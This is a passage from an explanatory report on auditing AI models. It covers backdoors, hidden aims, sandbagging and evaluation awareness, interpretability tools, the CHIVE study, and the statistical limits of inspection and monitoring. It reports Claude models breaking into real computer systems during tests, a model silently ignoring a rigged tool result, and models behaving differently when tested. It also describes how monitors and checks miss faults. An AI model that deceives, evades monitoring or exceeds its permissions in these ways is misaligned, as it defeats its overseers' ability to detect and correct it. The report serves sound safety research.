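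Accidental faults are probably harder to find than planted ones. Fine-tuning on a narrow topic leaves the readable traces described above, while a fault that develops during months of varied training may leave none. Casper and colleagues note that a planted trigger tends to have an unusually strong link to its output. Anthropic's hidden aim came with documents that explained it, and the outcome of the game depended on them.

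But planted behaviors can also be harder to find, because researchers train their models to hide them. A model that flatters its users because people rated flattering answers highly has not been trained to deny it. Taylor and colleagues add that a model trained directly to underperform can do so without reasoning about it. A model that came to underperform while pursuing some goal might write down its plan as it works on a task, where an auditor could read it.

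The unplanned error in AuditBench is a small natural experiment. An AI reader searched 11,060 audit records for behavior that the researchers had not planted. In about a fifth of the records, it found that some models continued past the end of their answers and invented the user's reply. The cause was a mistake in the stricter training against confession, where a user's message often appeared in place of the model's answer. Once someone looked for the error, it was easy to find by reading what the models had written. Subtler accidents in the same models could easily have gone unnoticed.

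Kane and colleagues tested a method on both planted and natural behaviors. They train a model briefly on open examples of a suspected behavior but allow only a small part of the trainable weights to change, usually between 3% and 25%. A model that already has the behavior in some hidden form should pick it up more readily than one that has to learn it from scratch. They measure this as

recovered share = behavior after training a few weights ÷ behavior after training all of them

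The method separated the five altered models from the controls, which the ten behavioral tests had failed to do. It also separated seven AuditBench models from the model they came from, even though the examples only resembled the hidden behavior.

For a natural case, the researchers used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes falsely claims to have run computer code. It showed no sign of this on their ordinary test prompts, and other researchers had needed a very large automated search to find prompts that bring it out. With 5% of the weights free to change, the recovered share was 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the search had not found in this model.

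With this method, the auditor does not need to know the trigger, and so avoids searching through a trillion phrases. But someone must still suspect the behavior, write examples of it, and have a normal model or other behaviors to compare with. The comparison shows a difference only when some of the trainable weights can change, because any model learns the behavior if all of them can and none does if too few can. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit, where nobody tells the auditor which behavior to look for.

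## Whether readings of a language model's internals add evidence

Anyone investigating a language model can easily check the transcript of what the user and the model wrote. A tool that reads activations supports the safeguard argument only if an auditor learns something from it that she could not have learned from the transcript or another simple check. The comparisons on AuditBench gave some reason to doubt that these tools add such evidence, since black-box tools did best there. The results of two later studies from 2026 seem to conflict on how useful activation-reading tools are, although three researchers worked on both.

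### What an explanation is worth

The uplift from a tool depends on what the auditor could already find out without it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, express this in terms of decisions. They start from the choice a person has to make, the facts that person is unsure of, and the payoff of each choice under each possible set of facts. The value of an explanation is then

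value = expected payoff of the best decision with it − expected payoff of the best decision without it

In a hypothetical example, an auditor must decide which of 100 models to release. She knows that 20 are faulty but not which ones. Releasing a sound model earns 10 points, releasing a faulty one loses 30, and holding a model back earns nothing. Without further evidence, her best choice is to release them all, which earns 80 × 10 − 20 × 30 = 200 points. A tool then gives her a suspicious or clean reading for each model.

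| Reading | Faulty models | Sound models | Payoff of releasing them | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 12 | 8 | 80 − 360 = −280 | hold back, for 0 |
| Clean | 8 | 72 | 720 − 240 = 480 | release, for 480 |

The tool raises her payoff from 200 to 480, so it is worth 280 points. But suppose she has already read the transcripts and they made her suspicious of the same 20 models. She would earn 480 without the tool, so it would be worth nothing to her, even though its readings are just as accurate.

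Guo and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind. An explanation that depends only on the input and the model's output adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has both. Such explanations can help real people only because people do not extract everything from the input themselves. The proof does not rule out a benefit from reading activations in an audit, because activations also depend on the model's weights. They could therefore reveal something about an unfamiliar model that even an ideal reader of its transcripts would not know.

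The value for an ideal reader is the most that any reader could get, and uplift measures how much of that value real readers get. Guo and colleagues compared the two in a simulated audit. They trained one model on online comments that included toxic ones and another on the same comments with the toxic ones removed. The auditor, the language model Qwen3-14B, saw an input and one to five of the most important sparse autoencoder features, and had to decide whether the model it was auditing had been trained on toxic comments.

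One or two features did not improve the auditor's accuracy. Three features raised it by 2 percentage points, four by 3 and five by 4. An ideal reader could have come close to the best possible result with only three features. The features therefore contained most of the useful evidence, but the auditor used little of it. Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar gap between good evidence and successful audits. The simulation covers only one simple question, and a stronger auditor might have used more of the evidence.

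Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Heatmaps from LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7. An improvement over having no tool can therefore have little to do with the content of the explanation.

### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder produces text that an auditor can read without first having to name features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the activation to one copy of the model, the writer, in place of a word in its instructions. The other copy, the rebuilder, saw only the writer's description. Training reduces a single error for both:

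error = average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation

The rebuilder learns by having its numbers corrected toward the originals. The writer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they led to a small error. The researchers report how much of the variation in the activations the pair recovers:

share recovered = 1 − error ÷ average squared distance of the activations from their mean

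If that average distance is 0.50 and the error is 0.15, the share is 0.70. The finished autoencoders recovered between 0.6 and 0.8.

This error can be low even if the description is false or unreadable. If the writer always used "carrot" for sadness and the rebuilder learned the same code, the rebuilder would recover the numbers just as well. In early experiments, some descriptions became garbled as the rebuilding improved. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be processing at a given point in a text. They acknowledge that these summaries introduce unknown biases.

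The researchers checked whether the descriptions contained a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The rebuilding became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. But individual statements were often false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a chronicle that the passage did not name. The rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training.

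Statements about broad themes were right more often than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at neighboring positions in the text were more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement usually harmed the rebuilding more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual statements. All these tests covered statements about the text, which anyone can check against the text itself. An auditor cares more about statements such as "the model expects a test", which she has nothing to check against. The writer is a full language model, so it could also infer something plausible that the activation does not contain.

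### What the tool found in Claude Opus 4.6

Because of these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treated the descriptions as hypotheses when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and checked them by other means. The faulty training examples they found supported their explanation of the answers in Russian. They also examined five conversations, each of which switched to a different language. In each, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. One prompt contained the word "vodka", which might have explained the Russian, but the model still answered in Russian when they replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

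In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's different result. Descriptions of the model's internals suggested that it had worked out the answer while reading the question and relied on that result. References to deception appeared only where it wrote the answer, which the researchers took as a sign that it had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. To check whether the model had relied on its own earlier calculation, they used attribution graphs, which estimate how much individual features contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active during the question and contributed more to the answer than a feature for numbers ending in 92.

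They also edited the descriptions to test whether their content affected the model's behavior. When Opus 4.6 began a rhyme about a carrot, the description of its activation at the end of the first line suggested that the next line would end in "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activations. In about half the attempts, the model then ended the next line with "mouse" or "house". This is stronger evidence than a plausible description alone, though some of the altered lines were odd.

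The tool may be most useful for detecting evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would look safer than it is, and it may not write that it has recognized one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described activations at 50 random positions in each response and counted the response if any description referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they counted more than 5% of responses. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

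Nobody can directly observe whether the model has recognized a test, so the researchers checked their measure by changing conditions that should affect recognition. The measure rose when they added a direction associated with tests to the model's activations, and fell when they subtracted it. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same. It flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations.

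The measure can also understate awareness that the model expresses in writing. This happened in a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, because the 50 random positions often missed the relevant sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure only to compare conditions. They mention an alternative that takes less computation, asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, but object that the model might work this out only when asked, or answer dishonestly. These are good reasons not to rely on the answer, but they do not show how much evidence the autoencoder adds to it.

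### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured uplift in a separate experiment on Anthropic's model with the hidden aim of pleasing reward models. In the original auditing game, every auditor who succeeded had access to the training data. In the new experiment, the auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

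| What the auditor could search | Effect of the natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|
| No training data | the auditor could find the hidden aim |
| All the training data | success became more frequent |
| Only the early training data, which included the documents about reward models | no benefit |

In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions across the answer, and found the habit labeled as a known error of reward models. The autoencoder had not been trained on the documents about these errors. A sparse autoencoder trained on general data did not reliably help in any condition. Its features covered individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the aim that connected them.

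The last row of the table shows how much the uplift depends on the alternatives. When the auditor could search only the early data, it soon searched for "reward model" and found the documents. With all the data, it mostly searched the later stages of training, where it expected problems to arise. More data therefore made searching less effective, and the tool partly made up for that.

The conditions also favored the tool in some ways. The researchers had made the autoencoder from the altered model, so the writer started with whatever that model had learned from the documents. They found a suitable layer using earlier research on the same model, and the output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models. They also changed the grading rules because the old ones gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals. The change may have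 been fair, but it affects comparisons with earlier results. The tool did not significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found.

The amount of computation also matters when comparing this method with a check that needs less. Training the autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, or word pieces, so describing every position becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

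### Predicting what an edited prompt will do

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested natural language autoencoders, activation oracles and sparse autoencoders on behaviors that nobody had planted. Several of them had helped develop the tools, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result. They built CHIVE, a system that finds odd behaviors and looks for their causes by editing prompts.

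CHIVE gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out unexpected behaviors and writes a yes-or-no question that identifies each one. It then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new responses to each version, and compares how often the behavior occurs. Another language model answers the yes-or-no question for every response.

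In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short piece of code:

randomNum(max, min) = random whole number from 0 to max − 1, plus min

For randomNum(10, 2), the result lies between 2 and 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently misled it.

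Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labeled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped the rest. The false claims were plausible too, because the investigator had thought those edits worth testing.

A separate language model, the predictor, then estimated the probability that each claim was true. Its input was the transcript, the behavior, how often the behavior occurred and the proposed edit. Some predictors could also use one of the tools up to five times. They could read activations but could not change them or run the edited prompt, since that would have been looking up the answer.

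The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. The scores are AUCs, for which guessing would give 0.5.

| Available to the predictor | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

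No tool improved on the transcript alone, and two made Gemini perform much worse. The tools didn't help on a second, smaller model either. Varying the number of tool calls and positions made no improvement, nor did having Claude Fable 5 work overnight on better instructions for using each tool.

### Why the descriptions did not help

Claude Opus 4.8, one of the predictors, changed its answer on 8% to 16% of the claims when given a tool, depending on the tool, but the corrections and new errors roughly canceled out. With the natural language autoencoder, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on claims where the edit had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on the others. The autoencoder's descriptions mostly made it more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect.

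One of the misleading cases involved a request about the goals that video streamers set. The user had not named a channel, so Gemma filled in "xqc", which it copied from a default value elsewhere in the prompt. Changing that value ended the behavior. But xQc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions were full of references to such streamers. Given these descriptions, the predictor predicted that the default did not matter, although it had previously rated the default as slightly more likely to matter than not.

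The descriptions helped the predictor in a case where Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The proposed edit added a reminder that the chatbot must answer in natural language. The descriptions did not mention the difference between models that can generate text and models that cannot, so the predictor correctly inferred that the reminder would have no effect.

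Karvonen and colleagues think the tools usually fail because their output does not connect cause and effect. The output almost always mentions both the feature that the edit would change and the behavior, but a reader can already see both in the transcript. To predict the effect of the edit, the reader needs to know whether the feature causes the behavior. For 479 true claims, Claude Opus 4.8 checked whether the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link, and found that they did for only three (0.6%). Including descriptions of every position in the transcript, even those the predictor had not chosen, raised this to only 1.2%.

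Weaker hints were more common, appearing for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. They therefore contained some information, but adding them to the prediction made from the transcript raised its AUC by only 0.001. The activations may contain the causal link in a form that these tools do not reveal, or recovering it may require examining the weights or the path a signal takes through the network.

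A related experiment tested whether a model has useful access to its own internals. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how edits would affect their own behavior and each other's, using the same amount of data for each. Both models improved, but neither predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. More training data might change this, since an earlier study with the same two models and a narrower task found an advantage for self-prediction.

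### Planted aims and ordinary mistakes

The two studies do not contradict each other, because they tested different tasks. In the audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the auditor had to discover an aim that the model concealed. The model's activations on a request for an omelette contained an unrelated idea, errors in reward models, which stood out when the descriptions mentioned it. In CHIVE, the cause was something in the prompt, such as the name "max", and the predictor needed to check a hypothesis it already had.

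Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help auditors in either study, and natural language autoencoders helped only when the auditor had not found the decisive evidence elsewhere. Together, the studies suggest that reading activations can help an auditor notice that a model connects an ordinary request with something strange, but not determine why it made an ordinary mistake. The benefit was found in a single altered model, so it is unknown how well it would extend to hidden aims that arise by accident.

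The cases from the audit of Opus 4.6 involve natural behaviors, so the autoencoder's success there seems harder to reconcile with CHIVE. However, the researchers used the autoencoder to suggest causes, which they then tested by other means. Karvonen and colleagues checked whether the autoencoder was needed even to suggest causes. They described four natural behaviors from the autoencoder study to two older Claude models, without giving the causes, and asked for their five best guesses. Both models had finished training before that study appeared, so they could not have remembered its answers.

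| Behavior | Opus 4.1: cause among first three guesses | Opus 4.5: cause among first three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in another language | 10 of 10 tries | 6 of 10 tries |
| Ignoring the calculation tool | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Planning a rhyme | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

An investigator could therefore have obtained the right hypothesis at almost no cost. The comparison somewhat favors the guessers, because the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and may have emphasized the relevant details. The investigator would still have to find out which guess was right, and CHIVE suggests that reading activations does not help much with that. A full CHIVE investigation, which tests the guesses directly, costs about $2.

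### Internals in reports published at release

Anthropic uses tools like these in its system cards, the reports it publishes when it releases a model. On Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues discuss what their result means for this practice and give several reasons why it may not apply.

CHIVE's most basic limitation is that it contains only questions that someone could answer by running the edited prompt. Auditors mainly turn to internals when they have no such check, for example to find out whether a model recognized a test without writing that it did. The behaviors in system cards are also more complex than a coding mistake, and a plan to fool a grader may be represented more clearly in the activations than confusion about the name "max". Investigators can also focus on cases where a tool's output is unusually specific or surprising, while CHIVE averaged over all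 cases.

Another difference is that system cards often describe what a model represented as true when it acted, rather than what would have changed its behavior. One example is the statement that a model viewed bypassing its permissions "as a legitimate strategy". A claim about an internal state can be useful even if nobody knows what the state caused. For instance, developers would want to know whether a model represented concealment.

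But Karvonen and colleagues point out that such statements often imply a causal claim. The statement about permissions is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them if it had represented the bypass as forbidden. CHIVE tested claims of this form and found no uplift. Timing is also a problem, because investigators often read activations after the model has acted, and a representation of having deceived someone is not the same as an intention to deceive.

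The researchers still consider the tools valuable, but would treat causal claims based on them as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. They also note that most case studies in system cards do not report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone. Without this comparison, nobody can tell how much the internals added, although agreement between two kinds of evidence can still be useful. Reports could provide the comparison by separating what was visible in the transcript from what only the tool revealed.

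### Two research teams change direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had drawn a similar lesson before either study appeared. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues announced that they had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They now work directly on safety problems and measure progress by experiment. They also recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and reading a model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail. Researchers who do this find out early whether a new tool helps.

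*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model as an example of pragmatic interpretability. In that work, simple steering of the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. Steering can provide the causal evidence missing from the descriptions in CHIVE, because researchers can observe how it affects the model's behavior. CHIVE excluded it for that reason, so its negative result does not apply to steering.

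Anthropic's interpretability team explained its own change a year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026). Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on understanding completely how networks work. It now gives more weight to research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misbehavior that a model does not reveal in writing and tracing unwanted behavior to its causes. Recent incidents, including attacks by Claude models on real computer systems, have increased the demand for such investigations. The team also continues some basic research.

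Lindsey's other main reason is that as models improve, they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, people who rely on transcripts will miss more, and tools that read activations will have more to add.

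It is unclear whether today's tools can supply the missing information. In CHIVE's main experiments, the models answered without any written reasoning, and the tools still did not help the predictors. But the models were fairly small and made mostly simple mistakes, so there may have been little unwritten reasoning to find. Newer tools are designed to reveal this kind of reasoning more directly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present the J++ lens, which translates activations from the middle of a network into words. In their preliminary tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions did. They did not compare it with an auditor who had only the transcript.

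## What inspection cannot guarantee once a model is in use

An inspector looks at a few hundred cases, but a model in use may process millions. Suppose the engineer with the arthritis model has a method whose explanations are always faithful, and she recognizes every fault they reveal. She inspects explanations for 300 X-rays, finds nothing wrong and releases the model. According to the fifth premise of the safeguard argument, this result will also hold for the X-rays she did not inspect, including next year's.

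### What a clean sample rules out

If a share p of all cases is faulty, the probability that 300 randomly drawn cases contain no fault is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

The engineer can calculate the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If inspection of a random sample of 300 cases finds no faults, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is about 1%. If the rate were higher, at least 95% of such samples would have revealed a fault. Dividing 3 by the number of inspected cases gives almost the same bound. For hospitals that take 100,000 knee X-rays a year, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 faulty diagnoses, so a clean sample of 300 does not rule out a lot of harm.

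Real readers also miss faults. If the engineer recognizes only one faulty case in five, she notices faults at a rate of p ÷ 5. Her clean sample shows only that p ÷ 5 is below 1%, so p could be almost 5%.

| Cases inspected, no fault noticed | Bound if she recognizes every fault | Bound if she recognizes one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% |

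She probably doesn't know how often she recognizes a fault. In the trial with hospital clinicians, heatmaps that displayed a model's fault did little to restore their accuracy, so one in five may be optimistic for some faults. To measure the rate, a colleague would have to mix cases with known faults into her sample without telling her which they are.

The bound also applies only to the average case. If 5% of the patients are children, a sample of 300 contains about 15 of them. For children alone, the bound is

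1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

The model could therefore fail on almost a fifth of children without the sample giving her any reason to suspect it.

All these figures assume that she draws her sample at random from the cases the model will meet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) shows how easily this assumption can fail. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into other organizations' real computer systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found three such incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have gone online. A fourth incident was in transcripts that its search had missed, so Anthropic would not have found it however carefully it read the 141,000.

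Random sampling does not protect against backdoors either, since the trigger may never occur in ordinary cases.

### When the inputs or the model change

Suppose the arthritis model fails on every X-ray from portable scanners, and these make up 0.5% of the images when the engineer draws her sample. The probability that her 300 images include none of them is

0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

In that case she correctly reports an upper bound of 1%, and the true rate is 0.5%. A year later, the hospital buys more portable scanners, which then produce 20% of its images. The model now fails on 20% of patients, although nobody has changed it.

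In principle, an explanation could help more here than a larger sample. An engineer who knew that the model used the width of the joint and nothing else could predict that it would ignore a new kind of hospital tag. No sample of past images can support a prediction like that. But the engineer would have to know that the model used nothing else, and heatmaps, concept scores and lists of features don't establish this.

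Models also change after release. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels et al., 2024) describes systems that continue to learn after release and may develop harmful behavior that was absent at certification. It cites a proposal for "dynamic certification", in which testers repeatedly revise the uses and settings permitted for a system. An update can also invalidate the inspection tools. A probe is trained on the activations of one version of a model, and if further training rearranges those activations, the probe may detect less or raise more false alarms, so it needs to be validated again after each update.

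### Explanations as automatic alarms

An organization can check every output while the model is in use instead of relying on one inspection. Software computes an explanation or a probe reading for each case and alerts a person when the result looks unusual. This removes the limits of sampling, and nobody has to find the fault in a heatmap by eye.

Researchers proposed an alarm of this kind in 2026 for networks that inspect industrial products. Such a network answers "defect" or "no defect", and the dangerous error is to miss a defect. The method computes two heatmaps, one for the evidence that distinguishes one answer from the other and one for everything the network responds to, whatever the answer. It then measures how much they overlap:

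overlap = area highlighted in both heatmaps ÷ area highlighted in at least one

If the two heatmaps together highlight 60 patches and share 30 of them, the overlap is 0.5. The difference between the heatmaps serves as a score for the answer's reliability, and an additional step increases this difference. With that step, the alarm caught every missed defect in tests on two image collections, but it also flagged more defect-free products. An alarm that flagged every product would also catch every defect, so the detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

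Language model companies use probes in a similar way. In January 2026, Google DeepMind described the probes it uses in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its researchers had found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, a practical example of a tool failing when its inputs change. New probe designs and more varied training data improved performance. In the same month, Anthropic described a two-stage system for Claude, in which a probe that needs little compute screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. These systems mainly detect users who want to misuse a model. Their use is evidence that probes are accurate enough and need little enough compute for large products, but it does not show that probes can detect a fault in the model itself.

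An alarm's usefulness depends heavily on how rare faults are. Suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs and 100 are faulty. The alarm catches 90% of the faulty outputs and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound outputs | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

Only 4.3% of the 2,088 alarms are real, so people have to check about 23 alarms to find one fault. At five minutes each, checking them all takes 174 hours, and a doctor who has dismissed 20 false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next one too. Still, checking outputs at random would find only one fault in every 1,000, so the alarm makes the search 43 times more efficient. Whether this is worth 174 hours depends on how much harm a fault can do.

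A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently of it, it confirms 81 of the 90 real alarms and only about 40 of the 1,998 false ones, so two thirds of the remaining alarms are real. But the number of missed faults rises from 10 to 19.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic looked for further break-ins in two stages. It first searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%). Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

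That is reassuring, but four rediscoveries are a small test of the search. A search that detects each incident with a probability of only 47% would still find all four 5% of the time:

0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05

Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the search, so they may have been easier to find than unknown ones.

### Evidence that does not come from explanations

Many other checks can be used after release, but each has different gaps. Tests on data from other sources can reveal shortcuts that work only where the training data came from, as the Indiana X-rays did for the pneumonia model. Reporting results separately for each subgroup reveals failures that an average hides. If a model is right for 94% of adults and 60% of children, and children are 5% of the patients, its overall accuracy is still 92.3%. But testers have to choose the subgroups, and if they compare only ages,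 they may miss failures on patients with a certain implant.

Shift detection compares new inputs with earlier ones. In one version, developers train a classifier to distinguish this month's images from last year's. If it does better than guessing, the images have changed. This doesn't require knowing the correct diagnoses, so it can run continuously and would quickly detect the portable scanners. But it cannot detect when the same inputs start to lead to different outcomes. If hospitals stopped sending asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, for example, the patients' records on arrival would look the same as before, but their risk of dying would be much higher.

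Formal verification proves mathematically that a network has a certain property for every input in a defined set, so it is the one approach here that does not depend on a sample. For example, a proof might show that changing pixel brightness by less than 1% cannot alter the diagnosis for a given X-ray. Fresz and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the computation required for realistic networks was often a problem for such methods. Even with faster computation, someone would still have to state the right property. A small change in brightness is easy to define in a formula, but nobody has a formula for "relies on the joint and not on the tag" that covers every possible X-ray. A proof about small changes in brightness also does not cover images from the portable scanners, which differ much more.

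A staged release limits the harm from faults that all these checks miss. The developer gives the model to a few users first and expands access if nothing goes wrong. This works best for faults that are common and easy to notice. If one case in 10,000 is faulty, the first 1,000 cases have only about a 10% chance of including a fault. It takes about 30,000 cases to raise that chance to 95%, and somebody still has to recognize the fault.

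Incident reports cover the inputs that people actually use, but they arrive after the event, sometimes long after. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, though it had happened in January 2026.

### How much two checks miss together

Because every check has gaps, organizations combine them. Suppose that the engineer examines heatmaps and also tests the model on X-rays from a second hospital, and that each check misses 30% of faults. If the misses are independent, the share of faults that escapes both is

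0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09

But if both checks miss the same faults, 30% still escape and the second check adds nothing. The true figure can be anywhere from 0% to 30%, and the two miss rates alone do not determine it.

Checks that use the same data are likely to miss the same faults. If none of the hospital's test images comes from a portable scanner, neither the test score nor the heatmaps will reveal the failure on such images. A language model that detects when it is being tested can defeat many tests at once, because they all depend on the model behaving as it would in ordinary use. A check that reads activations can therefore be worth including even if it detects fewer faults on its own, because its errors may have different causes from those of a behavioral test. The CHIVE experiments weaken this argument for one task, where reading activations added almost nothing to predictions made from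 the transcript.

Researchers can measure how often two checks miss the same faults by planting faults in a set of models, running both checks on each model and counting the faults that neither check detects. A buyer needs this number, and a developer who reports only the separate miss rate for each check leaves it out.

Combining checks also affects false alarms. If the engineer investigates whenever either check raises an alarm, and each wrongly flags 2% of sound cases, the combined rate is nearly 4% when the errors are independent. If she investigates only when both agree, the false alarms almost disappear, but she misses every fault that escapes either check. With independent misses of 30% each, that is 51% of faults:

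1 − 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.51

### Whether anyone needs to look inside

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that in medicine, demonstrated reliability matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they were right to, because they had good evidence that it worked. Many treatments with a convincing theory behind them have also turned out to be useless or harmful. On this view, a hospital should ask for careful tests of how a model performs in the setting where doctors will use it.

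Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam similarly argued in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot tell a doctor whether a particular prediction is right, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation, including tests on data from elsewhere. They still considered explanations useful to developers and auditors who examine a model as a whole. This distinction fits most of the evidence from user studies, which found that heatmaps seldom help people catch a model's errors.

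Orgad and colleagues defend inspecting a model's internals to assess alignment, meaning whether an AI system's goals match those of the people it is meant to serve. They ask how anyone could audit a model for backdoors with black-box tests alone, or credibly claim that it is incapable of deception without understanding how it makes decisions. They conclude that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability" because it concerns what a model is optimizing for.

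Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of fault in mind. A drug trial supports predictions about future patients because the drug stays the same and does not react to being in a trial. A diagnostic model resembles a drug in this respect as long as its inputs stay similar, so London's argument applies well to it. The comparison fails for a model with a backdoor, because the attacker decides when the trigger appears. It also fails for a language model that behaves differently when it detects a test. More trials of the same kind would not reveal either problem.

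Orgad and colleagues' argument for white-box methods shows at most that black-box tests are insufficient. Today's white-box methods may not catch what those tests miss, and some backdoors provably escape every efficient white-box test too. Orgad and colleagues also acknowledge that most white-box methods require a model's weights and activations, which the companies with the most powerful models usually keep private. Outside auditors may therefore be unable to use these methods.

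Nanda argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably detect deceptive AI and should be one of several imperfect defenses, alongside black-box methods such as monitoring what a model writes while it reasons. One of his reasons is that it is hard to prove that something is absent. A researcher who has examined 99% of a network and found no mechanism for deception cannot rule out one in the remaining 1%.

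One reply is that a developer who understood a network this thoroughly could run only the part people understand and discard the rest. This would work in principle, but critics point out that existing explanations account for much less, even in the small parts of a network that researchers have studied most closely. A reconstruction can also contain behavior nobody understands. A sparse autoencoder may rebuild activations accurately because the exact strengths of its features carry information that the features' names don't describe, just as the estimates in a concept bottleneck model can encode a hospital tag.

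The case for combining safeguards is strong if they fail for different reasons. But that doesn't determine how a developer should divide a limited budget between them, and spending money on reading activations may leave less for tests at a second hospital.

### What the EU's rules ask for

Three articles of the European Union's AI Act relate to explanations. They concern "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices as well as systems that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants.

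Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough that the organizations using them can interpret the outputs and use them appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its known limitations and, where applicable, any features that help explain its outputs. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, notice when something is wrong, and override or stop it. They must also remain aware of the danger of relying on it too much. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

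Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Articles 13 and 14 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
| Products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

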